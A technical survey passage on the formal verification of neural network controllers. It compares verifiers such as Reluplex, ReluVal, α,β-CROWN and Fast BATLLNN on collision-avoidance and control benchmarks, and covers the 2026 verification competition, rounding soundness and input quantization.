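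| Analysis | Queries | Verifier | CPU time | Average per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1.02 million | Reluplex | 15.9 hours | 56 ms |
| Mountain car | 1.02 million | ReluVal | 73 seconds | 0.071 ms |
| VerticalCAS, first study | 32.8 million | Reluplex | 175 hours | 19 ms |
| VerticalCAS, later study | 52.5 million | ReluVal | 5.54 hours | 0.38 ms |
| HorizontalCAS | 14.8 billion | ReluVal | 227 hours | 0.055 ms |

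Julian and Kochenderfer did not report running Reluplex on HorizontalCAS, so its running time there has to be extrapolated. The 14.8 billion queries would take about 26 CPU-years at 56 milliseconds per query, or about 9 CPU-years at the 19 milliseconds of the first VerticalCAS analysis. Both estimates are rough because the cells differ in size and the number of inputs varies, although all these networks have five hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons.

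The proof would still have been possible with a slow verifier, because the queries are independent and a thousand processors could do 26 CPU-years of work in about ten days. With ReluVal, the same machines would need about 14 minutes. The difference matters most when engineers change the networks, because each new set needs a new table. Julian and Kochenderfer, for example, retrained the HorizontalCAS networks.

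With the original networks, the analysis proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart, so no near-collision can occur. But it assumed that the intruder flies perfectly straight and that the pilot turns at exactly the advised rate. When Julian and Kochenderfer loosened these assumptions slightly, the calculation no longer ruled out a near-collision. Over-approximation may have been the cause. They could have cut the cells further to find out, but that would have required even more queries. Instead, they trained new networks that give warnings more readily, and could then allow the turn rates of both aircraft to deviate by 0.2 degrees per second. This is still a small allowance compared with the system's normal turn rates of 1.5 or 3.5 degrees per second.

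The proof also covers only one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. When both flew at the same speed, the analysis failed because over-approximation let the intruder come closer than it really could. Covering a range of speeds would add two dimensions to the grid. With only ten ranges for each speed, the number of queries would rise to 1.5 trillion. These would take about 2.6 CPU-years at 55 microseconds per query, or about 2,600 CPU-years at Reluplex's 56 milliseconds. These figures are again extrapolations, and they don't account for five-input networks, which would probably be larger and slower to verify.

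Some of this work may be unnecessary. Julian and Kochenderfer looked for how close an intruder could first appear without causing a near-collision. The proof succeeded for every intruder that starts outside a circle of radius 6,800 feet centred 4,800 feet ahead of the aircraft, but failed for a circle of radius 6,000 feet centred 4,000 feet ahead. They concluded that a safety proof does not need to analyse the entire state space, and that coarser cells might be enough in the unimportant parts.

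### Small cells make each query faster

Julian and Kochenderfer point out that many verifiers work faster on smaller input boxes, so checking many small cells may take no longer than checking fewer large ones. In the one-variable example, each neuron can be active or inactive on the cell from −1 to 1. On the cell from 0 to 1, one neuron always outputs zero and the other passes its input through unchanged, so the network is a linear formula. When a cell is small enough that nearly every neuron stays in one of these two states, the verifier has few cases to distinguish, and the first set of bounds is usually enough to answer the query.

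This effect can offset some of the time added by cutting cells into smaller ones. In three dimensions, halving the sides of every cell makes eight times as many cells, so the total time stays the same if each query becomes eight times faster. But even the easiest query requires one pass through the network, so once queries are that fast, cutting the cells further increases the total time.

Julian and Kochenderfer saw the reverse effect when they added sensor error to HorizontalCAS. They assumed that the measured position of the intruder could be wrong by up to 5 percent of its distance. To cover every position the sensors might report for a cell, they enlarged each cell before querying the verifier. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, this adds 1,000 feet on every side. The number of cells, networks and advisories stayed the same, but ReluVal took about 100 times as long. That suggests roughly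 23,000 CPU-hours in total and 5 or 6 milliseconds per query.

The proof still failed because, in many of the enlarged cells, the network could advise both a strong left and a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory was. The calculation therefore could not rule out an encounter in which the advice keeps switching sides until the aircraft nearly collide. Neither a finer grid nor a faster verifier would have removed this ambiguity, because the 5 percent margin stays the same however small the cells are. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily in training, or adding a rule against repeated reversals like the one that fixed VerticalCAS.

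## How fast general-purpose verifiers are, and what their speed costs

On the mountain car, ReluVal answered the same million queries almost 800 times faster than Reluplex. The two verifiers differ mainly in how they treat undecided neurons. A neuron is undecided on an input box if its sum is positive for some inputs in the box and negative for others. A verifier can treat each of the remaining neurons as a linear formula.

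### Why a query can be slow

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so twenty can produce up to about a million. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were undecided, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Most of these cases cannot occur, but the verifier has to determine which ones can.

The proof by Katz and colleagues that verification is NP-complete means that this difficulty is probably unavoidable in the worst case. One can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to make every clause true by setting each variable to true or false. Nobody knows a method that solves all such puzzles quickly. Now give a network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. ReLU neurons can compute

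1 − max(0, 1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)),

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, as long as a, b and c are each 0 or 1. They can also compute a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. Asking whether some input gives 1 for every clause and 0 for every variable is a verifier query, and the answer solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle.

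This describes only the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables each, and Ladner and colleagues report that four of the thirteen tools solved all of them.

### Exact search: Reluplex

Reluplex searches for a counterexample using an extension of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and limits. It represents each neuron with two variables, one for its sum and one for its output. It allows their values to be inconsistent at first, then fixes the inconsistencies one by one.

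Take a network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and ask whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. This is how Reluplex finds one:

1. Every variable starts at 0. The network's output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, so Reluplex raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. The first neuron's sum is still 0, which doesn't match its output, so Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5.
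4. That sum is x itself, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's sum becomes −0.5 and its output stays 0, as it should.

All the values now agree, and Reluplex has found x = 0.5 without splitting any neuron into cases. In Katz and colleagues' experiments, it split a neuron only after repairing it five times. Each split tightens the limits on other variables, which often determines whether more neurons are active or inactive. If the limits contradict each other, Reluplex abandons the case, and it can undo several splits at once when an early one caused the contradiction.

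Reluplex takes longer on a true property than on a false one because it has to rule out every case. Proving property 1 on 41 ACAS Xu networks took 1.5 million splits and 110 hours, or about 2.7 hours per network.

### Symbolic intervals: ReluVal

In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) built ReluVal on interval arithmetic, but it carries formulas in the inputs through the network for as long as possible. It doesn't search through combinations of neuron states. If a neuron is active on the whole box, ReluVal keeps its formula, and if the neuron is inactive on the whole box, the formula becomes 0. If the neuron is undecided, ReluVal generally has to replace the formula with a plain range of numbers.

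The steering controller from the first section shows the benefit. It has h₁ = max(0, s + d), h₂ = max(0, s − d) and u = h₁ − h₂, with speeds s from 2 to 4 and offsets d from −3 to 3. On the whole box, both neurons are undecided, so symbolic intervals give the same ±7 degrees as plain ones. On the half with speeds from 3 to 4, neither sum can be negative, so symbolic intervals keep both formulas. The speed then cancels, leaving u = 2d, which lies between −6 and 6. On the half with speeds from 2 to 3, plain intervals already give ±6. The three passes, one on the whole box and one on each half, therefore prove that the steering angle stays within the limit of 6.5 degrees, and even within 6.

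In Wang and colleagues' tests, the formulas removed about 86 percent of the error of plain intervals. Cutting the box reduces the remaining error. They proved that cutting every input's range into N parts makes the error bound N times smaller, so enough cuts achieve any desired precision. To limit the number of cuts, ReluVal estimates how strongly the output depends on each input, multiplies this by the width of the input's range, and cuts the range of the input with the largest product. If the output can only rise or only fall as an input increases, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range.

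On the ACAS Xu properties, ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. It took less than four hours on eight processor cores to settle one property that Reluplex had failed to settle in five days.

### Linear bounds on a GPU: α,β-CROWN

Plain ranges for undecided neurons discard all information about the inputs. A linear relaxation keeps some of it by enclosing the neuron's output between two straight lines. If the sum z lies between a negative number L and a positive number H, then

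αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ H(z − L)/(H − L),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through its corner.

In the steering example, both sums lie between −1 and 7. The upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂ give

u ≤ ⅞(s + d + 1) − α(s − d).

With α = 0, the right-hand side can still reach 7. With α = 1 its maximum is 6.25, and with α = ⅞ the speed cancels and the maximum is 6.125. The lower bounds are symmetric, so a single pass over the whole box proves the limit of 6.5 degrees.

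| Method, cutting along the speed axis | Passes to prove ±6.5 | Passes to prove ±6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 5 | impossible |
| Symbolic intervals | 3 | 3 |
| Linear relaxation with α = H/(H − L) | 1 | 3 |

The α in the last row makes the two lines parallel. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) improved on ReluVal by using this α, which removed about 60 percent more error on average than symbolic intervals did.

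The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts each α to get the tightest bound. The β refers to its technique for including the extra constraints that arise when it splits neurons. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier computes a bound. The verifier starts with the formula for the network's output and works backwards. It replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with one of that neuron's two lines, chosen by the sign of the neuron's weight. Then it writes each neuron's sum in terms of the previous layer, and repeats these steps until only the inputs are left. This takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic operation in training a network. The limits L and H for each neuron come from running the same procedure on the earlier part of the network.

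For control problems, α,β-CROWN usually works in three stages. It first searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points. If that fails, it computes one set of bounds for the whole box. If those are too loose, it uses branch and bound, in which it cuts the box into pieces, bounds each one, discards the pieces it has proved and cuts the rest again. A graphics processor (GPU) can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once.

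Two simple entries in the 2026 competition give a rough idea of how much linear bounds and cutting boxes each contribute. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 139 instances in which the property is true. SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds but never cuts the box, proved 54 of them. Agate, an early prototype that cuts boxes on a GPU but uses plain intervals, proved 85. α,β-CROWN, which uses both linear bounds and cutting, proved all 139.

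### Hard queries, single calls and bulk rates

A fast verifier may be one that solves a hard query quickly, returns quickly from a single easy call, or answers many easy queries per second in bulk. A tool can be good at one of these and poor at another.

The time a verifier takes on a hard query matters when one query covers a large region. This happens, for example, when an engineer checks a derived property like the one for the crosswind car over its whole range of sensor readings. In most closed-loop proofs, however, the sets are small and the queries are easy.

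The time propagation takes depends on the time per call, including any time needed to start the program and load the network. The boxes for each control step come from the results of the previous step, so the program cannot prepare all its queries in advance. The proof for the adaptive cruise control system made 600 calls in half a second, less than a millisecond per call. With five seconds of start-up per call, it would have taken 50 minutes.

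Tabulation depends on the bulk rate, because every cell is known at the start and no query depends on another's result. ReluVal answered about 14,000 queries per second on the mountain car and about 18,000 per second per processor on HorizontalCAS.

GPUs widen the gap between a verifier's speed on single boxes and its speed on large batches. Suppose a GPU needs 10 milliseconds to bound 10,000 boxes together, and almost as long to bound one. Tabulation can then process a million boxes per second, but propagation that sends one box at a time can process only about a hundred. Propagation can use the GPU better by splitting its sets into many cells and sending all the cells of a step together.

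### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, mainly tests how many hard queries a tool can solve within a time limit. Under the 2026 rules, a tool gets 10 points for proving a true property or finding a counterexample to a false one, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The rules give no bonus for speed. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers dropped that bonus in 2025. The organisers measure each tool's start-up time on tiny networks, but only to adjust the time limits.

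The regular part of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks worth up to 100 points each. These were the six best tools:

| Rank | Tool | Score | ACAS Xu instances solved (of 186) | Start-up time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 186 | 5.6 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 186 | 1.7 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 186 | 7.5 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 183 | 3.2 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 177 | 8.2 |
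| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 184 | 1.0 |

Vibecheck was a new verifier that its developers wrote in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It uses many of the same techniques as α,β-CROWN.

The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017, with properties 1 to 4 now applied to all 45 networks. The time limit was 116 seconds per instance. Properties 5 to 10 each apply to a single network, so their 2017 and 2026 times are easy to compare. The 2026 times exclude start-up time.

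| Property | Result | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 (s) | PyRAT, 2026 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | holds | 5.4 hours | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 6 | holds | 50 hours | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| 7 | violated | no answer | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | violated | 11 hours | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 9 | holds | 28 hours | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | holds | 5.5 hours | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The new tools ran on a cloud machine with a GPU, so some of the improvement comes from hardware. They also settled property 7, which forbids strong turns at large vertical separation. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

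Most of α,β-CROWN's times on this benchmark were between a quarter of a second and two and a half seconds. One instance of property 2 was much harder, and eight of the thirteen tools failed to solve it. α,β-CROWN solved it in 12.9 seconds, PyRAT in 13.1 and Vibecheck in 18.1.

These results are good evidence that a network of 300 neurons with five inputs is no longer a serious obstacle when a closed-loop proof needs a few large queries, but they are weak evidence about proofs that need millions of small ones. The competition restarts each tool for every instance, and starting α,β-CROWN takes as long as ReluVal needed for about 79,000 queries on the mountain car. A million starts would take 65 days, not counting verification. An engineer would avoid this by keeping the program running and sending it cells in large batches, but the competition does not measure the tools' speed when used that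 way. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future competitions.

The ranking could also look different if it rewarded speed on easy queries. A tool that takes 100 seconds on an instance scores as much as one that takes a tenth of a second, so developers gain no points by making easy queries faster. Many of the benchmarks concern large image classifiers with thousands of inputs. A controller with a handful of inputs needs a verifier that is good at splitting input boxes, and the overall score is a poor measure of that.

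### Faster bounds need more cells

Faster methods tend to give looser bounds, and Everett traces this trade-off beyond intervals and linear relaxation. Methods based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that takes more computation, can give tighter bounds than either. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) enclose each neuron's behaviour with curves as well as straight lines. More curves can give a tighter enclosure, but they make the optimisation problem larger.

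The extra time that a tighter bound justifies depends on the number of state variables. Suppose two methods' errors shrink in proportion to cell width, and the faster method's error is twice as large on any given cell. To reach the same precision, the faster method needs cells half as wide along every axis, or 2ⁿ times as many cells for n state variables. The slower method then takes less time overall if it takes less than 4 times as long per cell with two variables, or less than 64 times as long with six.

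This estimate assumes that every cell needs the same precision. But nearly all the cells in the mountain car table had only one possible action, and a loose bound may be enough for many of those. So it makes sense to try a fast method first and use the slower one only on the cells the fast one can't settle, much as α,β-CROWN tries a single set of bounds before it starts splitting the problem into parts.

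Looseness also builds up inside the network. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* proves that an error in an early layer can grow exponentially as it passes through the later ones, so a slightly tighter bound on the first layers can avoid many cuts.

### Rounding errors

The definition of a sound verifier assumes exact arithmetic, but fast verifiers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a neuron's output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002, but the computer rounds both bounds to 0. If the next layer multiplies this output by 1,000, the true range is 0.00001 to 0.00002, but the computed range is still 0. The computed range doesn't contain the true one, so a proof that relies on it may be wrong.

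Exact arithmetic would prevent rounding errors, but Katz and colleagues say it is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex instead uses floating-point numbers and measures its accumulated error at regular intervals. If the error exceeds one millionth, it recomputes its equations from the original ones. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness. Wang and colleagues checked some of Reluplex's counterexamples and found false ones caused by rounding.

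ReluVal instead rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the computed range still contains the true one and is only slightly wider than necessary. PyRAT's developers also describe their tool as sound under floating-point arithmetic, but in 2026 they limited this claim to runs on a CPU, and PyRAT uses a GPU for larger networks. For those networks, an engineer may have to choose between the GPU's speed and the stronger guarantee.

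A false counterexample is usually easy to detect, because anyone can run the network on that input. A false proof is harder to notice and more dangerous, because in tabulation it could hide a path that leads to a collision. The HorizontalCAS table takes 14.8 billion queries, so if one query in a million wrongly ruled out an action, the table would contain about 14,800 such errors.

The competition catches only some of these mistakes. The organisers know the correct answers for a few benchmarks. For the rest, they usually discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026 they counted one wrong answer each for α,β-CROWN and CORA, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. These figures include missing and invalid counterexamples, so the number of false proofs may be lower. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that the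 usual gradient searches are unlikely to find, to expose tools that declare a property true too readily. α,β-CROWN's one wrong answer was on this benchmark.

Because computers can round differently, a counterexample very close to the permitted limit may be valid on one and invalid on another, so the organisers judge every reported counterexample by running it in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot count against a tool that claimed a proof. A controller on board an aircraft also computes with rounded numbers, so even a flawless proof about the exact network doesn't exactly describe the controller's behaviour. An engineer who can bound the rounding error can account for the difference by proving a slightly stricter limit than the plant requires.

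A more thorough remedy is to make the verifier produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Khalife and colleagues mention two further options for their own bounds, either solvers that account for rounding or machine-checked proofs in an interactive theorem prover. Such checks add time to every query, which matters little for a single large query but could add up to a lot for a table with billions of entries.

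## Networks restricted so that they can be verified quickly

A verifier spends much of its time finding out which of a ReLU network's many linear formulas matter. Ferlez and Shoukry proposed building controllers in a form that makes this search unnecessary, because the formulas can be read directly from the network's weights. Ferlez and colleagues based the verifier Fast BATLLNN on this idea. It accepts only networks of that form and only box-shaped limits on the output.

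### Maximums of minimums

An affine function is a linear formula plus a constant, such as 1 − x. A two-level lattice (TLL) network with one output starts from N affine functions ℓ₁ to ℓ_N. It arranges them in M groups, takes the minimum within each group, and outputs the largest of these minimums:

f(x) = max over j of ( min over i in s_j of ℓᵢ(x) )

The set s_j lists the functions in group j, and one function can belong to several groups. ReLU neurons can compute maximums because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a), and they can compute minimums in a similar way. A TLL network is therefore a ReLU network whose weights follow a fixed pattern. A controller with several outputs uses one TLL network per output.

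Here is a small example with three affine functions in two groups:

f(x) = max( min(x, 1 − x), −x − 1 )

Between x = −2 and x = 2, its graph falls from 1 to −0.5, rises to 0.5, and falls again to −1.

The TLL form does not limit what a controller can do, because every ReLU network computes a continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces, and some TLL network computes the same function. The construction divides the input space into regions in which no two of the affine functions cross. For each region, it groups all the affine functions that lie on or above the ReLU network's output there. The minimum of this group equals the output in that region and provably never exceeds it elsewhere. The maximum of these minima therefore equals the output everywhere.

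The steering controller from the first section, for example, computes u = max(0, s + d) − max(0, s − d) from the speed s and the sideways offset d. For any speed that isn't negative, this is the same as

u = max( min(2d, s + d), d − s ).

### Proving an upper limit

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that f(x) is at most 1.2 for every x from −2 to 2. A counterexample would be an x with f(x) > 1.2. A maximum exceeds 1.2 if at least one of its terms does, and a minimum exceeds 1.2 only if all of its functions do. A counterexample would therefore have to satisfy one of these two systems:

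- x > 1.2 and 1 − x > 1.2, with x between −2 and 2. This requires x to be above 1.2 and below −0.2.
- −x − 1 > 1.2, with x between −2 and 2. This requires x to be below −2.2.

Neither system has a solution, so the limit holds. If the limit were 0.8, the second system would only require x to be below −1.8, and x = −2 would be a counterexample.

With more inputs, Fast BATLLNN tests one system per group by linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities or showing that none exist. Linear programming works with "at least" instead of "more than", so when a solution lies exactly on the limit, the tool may need up to N more linear programs for that group. The set of allowed inputs can be any convex shape with flat sides, not just a box.

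For the steering controller, two tests prove the exact limit of 6 degrees for speeds s from 2 to 4 and offsets d from −3 to 3. Exceeding this limit would require 2d > 6 or d − s > 6, and both are possible only with an offset above 3.

### Proving a lower limit

Lower limits are harder to verify. The maximum falls below a limit only if every group's minimum does, and a group's minimum does if any function in the group does. A counterexample is therefore a point where at least one function from each group is below the limit. Testing every selection of one function per group could take far too long, since 64 groups of two functions allow 2⁶⁴ selections, or about 18 billion billion.

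Most of these selections cannot occur. Each affine function equals the limit at a single point if there is one input, along a line if there are two, and in general on a hyperplane. The N hyperplanes cut the input space into regions, and within each region every function stays on one side of the limit. The verifier only has to check, for each region, whether every group has a function below the limit there.

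To prove that the example function is at least −1.2, the tool cuts the line at −1.2, 0.2 and 2.2, where the three functions equal −1.2. The last point lies outside the allowed inputs, which leaves three regions:

| Region | Functions below −1.2 | Group {x, 1 − x} below the limit? | Group {−x − 1} below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1.2 | x | yes | no |
| −1.2 to 0.2 | none | no | no |
| 0.2 to 2 | −x − 1 | no | yes |

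No region has both groups below the limit, so the property holds. It would fail with a limit of −0.8, because 1 − x and −x − 1 are both below −0.8 when x is above 1.8.

For two inputs and 64 affine functions, there are at most 2,081 regions. Fast BATLLNN starts in one region and finds its neighbours by crossing one hyperplane at a time. It explores the regions in rounds, grouped by how many hyperplanes separate them from the starting region, and divides each round among the available processors. It can discard explored rounds to save memory, and it stops as soon as it finds a violation.

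### Polynomial in neurons, exponential in inputs

The earlier algorithm of Ferlez and Shoukry accepts any convex, flat-sided set of permitted outputs, including sets that relate one output to another. It cuts the input space wherever two affine functions are equal. Within each region the order of the functions is fixed, so the network reduces to one affine function per output, which linear programming can check. But with two inputs, 64 functions can produce 2,016 lines, one for each pair, and these can cut the plane into about 2 million regions. Fast BATLLNN uses box-shaped limits, so it can compare each function with a number instead of with every other function, which reduces the maximum to 2,081 regions.

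The same difference appears in the worst-case running times. For a network with one output and n inputs, these grow in proportion to the following expressions, where n is held fixed and LP is the time for one linear program:

| Algorithm | Running time |
|---|---|
| Ferlez and Shoukry, any flat-sided limit | M · N²ⁿ⁺³ · LP |
| Fast BATLLNN, lower limit | M · Nⁿ⁺³ · LP |
| Fast BATLLNN, upper limit | M · N · LP |

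The linear programs in the first row are also larger. For a fixed number of inputs, all three running times are polynomial in N and M, and therefore in the number of neurons. Ferlez and Shoukry proved a similar result for ordinary ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Each neuron in such a network switches on or off across one hyperplane, so 300 neurons with two inputs have at most 45,151 combinations of states rather than 2³⁰⁰. With five inputs, the maximum is about 20 billion.

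These theorems do not contradict the NP-completeness of verification, because n appears in the exponent. A 3-SAT puzzle, the kind used to show that verification is hard, can also be written as a TLL network. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and read a value above 0.5 as "true" and a value below 0.5 as "false". The clause "a or not b or c" becomes the group

min(1 − a, b, 1 − c),

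which is below 0.5 exactly when the clause is true. The maximum over all clauses is below 0.5 exactly when the puzzle is solved, so asking whether 0.5 is a valid lower limit amounts to asking whether the puzzle has no solution. The hyperplanes cut each input's range in half, and the regions are the possible assignments of true and false. With 20 variables there are about a million of them, and Fast BATLLNN might have to visit them all.

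For controllers, the number of state variables therefore matters more than network size. With 64 affine functions, the maximum number of regions is 2,081 for two inputs, 8.3 million for five and 4.2 trillion for twelve. Actual queries can be much easier. Ferlez and colleagues tested random networks with 64 functions, 64 groups and up to 30 inputs on 32 processor cores, and none reached the 300-second time limit. They suspect that their method of generating networks stops producing harder ones beyond a certain number of inputs. The properties were also a random mix of upper and lower bounds, many of them false, and the tool can stop early on a false one. In a second test, with 15 inputs and up to 512 functions, some queries timed out.

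### The comparison of 2021

Ferlez and colleagues compared Fast BATLLNN with three general verifiers, including their own PeregriNN. They used 240 random TLL networks with two inputs, one output and between 8 and 64 affine functions. The largest had 16,384 neurons. Each property was a random upper or lower limit on the output for inputs between −2 and 2, and each tool had 300 seconds per property.

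| Verifier | Properties decided (of 240) | Average time relative to Fast BATLLNN, 4 cores | The same, 24 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast BATLLNN | 240 | 1 | 1 |
| nnenum | 193 | 960 | 435 |
| PeregriNN | 186 | 1,000 | 500 |
| α,β-CROWN | 153 | 1,800 | 1,370 |

Fast BATLLNN decided all 240 properties in 17 seconds on four cores. The comparison has two weaknesses, both of which favour it.

Fast BATLLNN and the other tools worked from different descriptions of the same networks. Most of the general verifiers could not read a network with parallel branches, so Ferlez and colleagues "flattened" each network into one stack of fully connected layers and filled the missing connections with zeros. They call this highly sub-optimal but found no alternative. The flattened networks have up to 67 million parameters, whereas 64 affine functions of two inputs have only 192 coefficients, and a table of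 4,096 yes-or-no entries is enough to list which functions belong to which of 64 groups. Fast BATLLNN used this compact description, while the other tools had to process the large matrices.

The hardware may also have limited α,β-CROWN to a fraction of its normal speed, because α,β-CROWN gets much of that speed from a GPU. Ferlez and colleagues ran the tests in a virtual machine, and they list its processor cores and memory but no GPU.

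### Results in the competition

The annual competition later provided a fairer test with tllverifybench, a benchmark Ferlez contributed that consists of some of the same networks, again flattened. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report results for 32 instances in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. The property was true in 15 instances and false in 17. Fast BATLLNN, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each decided all 32. Fast BATLLNN did so without a GPU, while the other two each had one. Four other general verifiers decided between 17 and 22.

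Fast BATLLNN was still much faster on the true properties. These are the times for the three instances that took NeuralSAT longest, excluding start-up:

| Instance | Fast BATLLNN (s) | α,β-CROWN (s) | NeuralSAT (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.03 | 18.9 | 44.9 |
| 28 | 0.27 | 16.6 | 70.0 |
| 31 | 0.63 | 16.9 | 72.8 |

On the true properties, Fast BATLLNN was usually between ten and several hundred times faster than α,β-CROWN. It started in 0.3 seconds, compared with 5.7 for α,β-CROWN and 3.6 for NeuralSAT. On false properties its advantage was smaller and sometimes disappeared. Marabou, another general verifier, found most of the 17 counterexamples in about a hundredth of a second, not counting 1.1 seconds of start-up. A special architecture therefore helps most when a property is true and the verifier has to rule out every input as a counterexample.

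Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, five general verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and SobolBox) decided all 32 instances of the benchmark, and two more decided 31. SobolBox came twelfth of thirteen overall, which suggests that networks with two inputs are no longer a demanding test. General verifiers can now decide these queries within the time limit, but the results do not show whether they are as fast as Fast BATLLNN, because the score ignores speed and Fast BATLLNN did not take part.

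### How many affine functions a controller needs

The polynomial running times apply to the size of the TLL network, which can be far larger than a deep network that computes the same function. Consider a layer of two neurons that computes

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the result into another such layer gives two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number. Twenty layers contain only 40 neurons, but their output has 2²⁰ straight pieces, each with a different affine function. A TLL network would have to list all of these roughly one million functions. Ferlez and Shoukry point out this exponential growth and note that their theorems therefore measure difficulty by a network's size, not by the complexity of the function it computes.

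A TLL network sometimes has the advantage because it needs to store an affine function only once, even if the function applies in many separate regions. This could suit a controller that gives the same few commands in many different situations.

Ferlez and colleagues do not attempt to convert existing deep networks. They suggest that the speed of verification is very likely worth the loss of efficiency, but they do not measure that loss. They also suggest training or designing the controller as a TLL network from the start, which avoids conversion. AReN, the method for imitating model predictive control, produces TLL networks. Neither approach helps an engineer who has to verify a large deep network that someone else has already trained, unless it contains few affine functions.

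### Use in a closed loop

Box-shaped limits suit propagation, but Fast BATLLNN only tests limits that it is given. A program can find the limits that propagation needs by repeated halving, and ten queries narrow a limit to about a thousandth of its initial range. Box-shaped limits are poorly suited to the tables used to verify collision avoidance systems. To determine whether a network can choose "strong left" in a cell, the verifier has to compare that advisory's score with the others, and no box around the scores expresses this comparison exactly.

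For a linear plant with a single command, the TLL form also lets a verifier check the next state without cutting the state space into cells. In the earlier example, the next state is x + u. Adding x to a maximum of minimums is the same as adding x to every affine function inside it, so the next state is itself the output of a TLL network. With u = −0.5x, the only affine function becomes 0.5x, and two queries, one for each limit, prove that the next state stays between −0.5 and 0.5. With several commands, the next state depends on a sum of TLL network outputs and no longer has such a compact form. The slower algorithm of Ferlez and Shoukry still works in this case because it reduces the whole network to affine functions in each region.

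Ferlez and Shoukry tested this algorithm on random linear plants with two state variables. They used it to check whether a given set of states was invariant, meaning that the controller would never let the plant leave it. None of the sets was invariant, so the program always found a counterexample and could stop early. The experiment shows that the method can check a closed-loop property, but not how long a successful proof would take.

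The published tests also don't show how fast Fast BATLLNN would be on the millions of small cells that motivated it. It took between a hundredth and two-thirds of a second on most of the competition's queries, which cover the whole input range. ReluVal averaged about 0.07 milliseconds on the small cells of the mountain car, but the networks and queries are too different for a direct comparison. Small cells should also make Fast BATLLNN faster, since few hyperplanes pass through each one. But at a hundredth of a second per query, a million queries would still take almost three hours.

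## Needing fewer or cheaper queries instead of a faster verifier

Ferlez and colleagues' third premise is that the time per query determines which closed-loop proofs are feasible. This assumes that the number and kind of queries are fixed, but an engineer can change both, and a better proof strategy may save more time than a faster verifier. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) make this objection in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, after using thousands of GPU-hours on their own proofs. They agree that more efficient verifiers would help, but call a more effective strategy "crucial".

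Rounding the state simplifies each query by replacing it with a single run of the network. Unrolling reduces the number of queries by merging several control steps into one larger query. A certificate can avoid stepping through time.

### Rounding the input

A query is hard because it covers infinitely many inputs. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, avoid this by adding a rounding step to the controller, which moves every sensor reading to the nearest point of a fixed grid before it reaches the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so a program can check a property by running the network on each one.

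The grid for an ACAS Xu-like system has 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 relative headings and four speeds for each aircraft, or 860,672 points. One processor core ran a network of 250 hidden neurons on all of them in 0.384 seconds and a network of 700 in 0.866 seconds, or about a microsecond per point for the larger network. Property 9, one of the ten properties from 2017, covers only 60 of the points. Checking those took 2 milliseconds for either network, while ReluVal needed 0.6 seconds for the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger. However, ReluVal was proving a stronger statement, about every input in the range rather than just the 60 points.

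The time saved would also be large on small cells. At the rate at which Julian and Kochenderfer sampled the mountain car network, running it once for every cell would take about two seconds, compared with 73 seconds for ReluVal.

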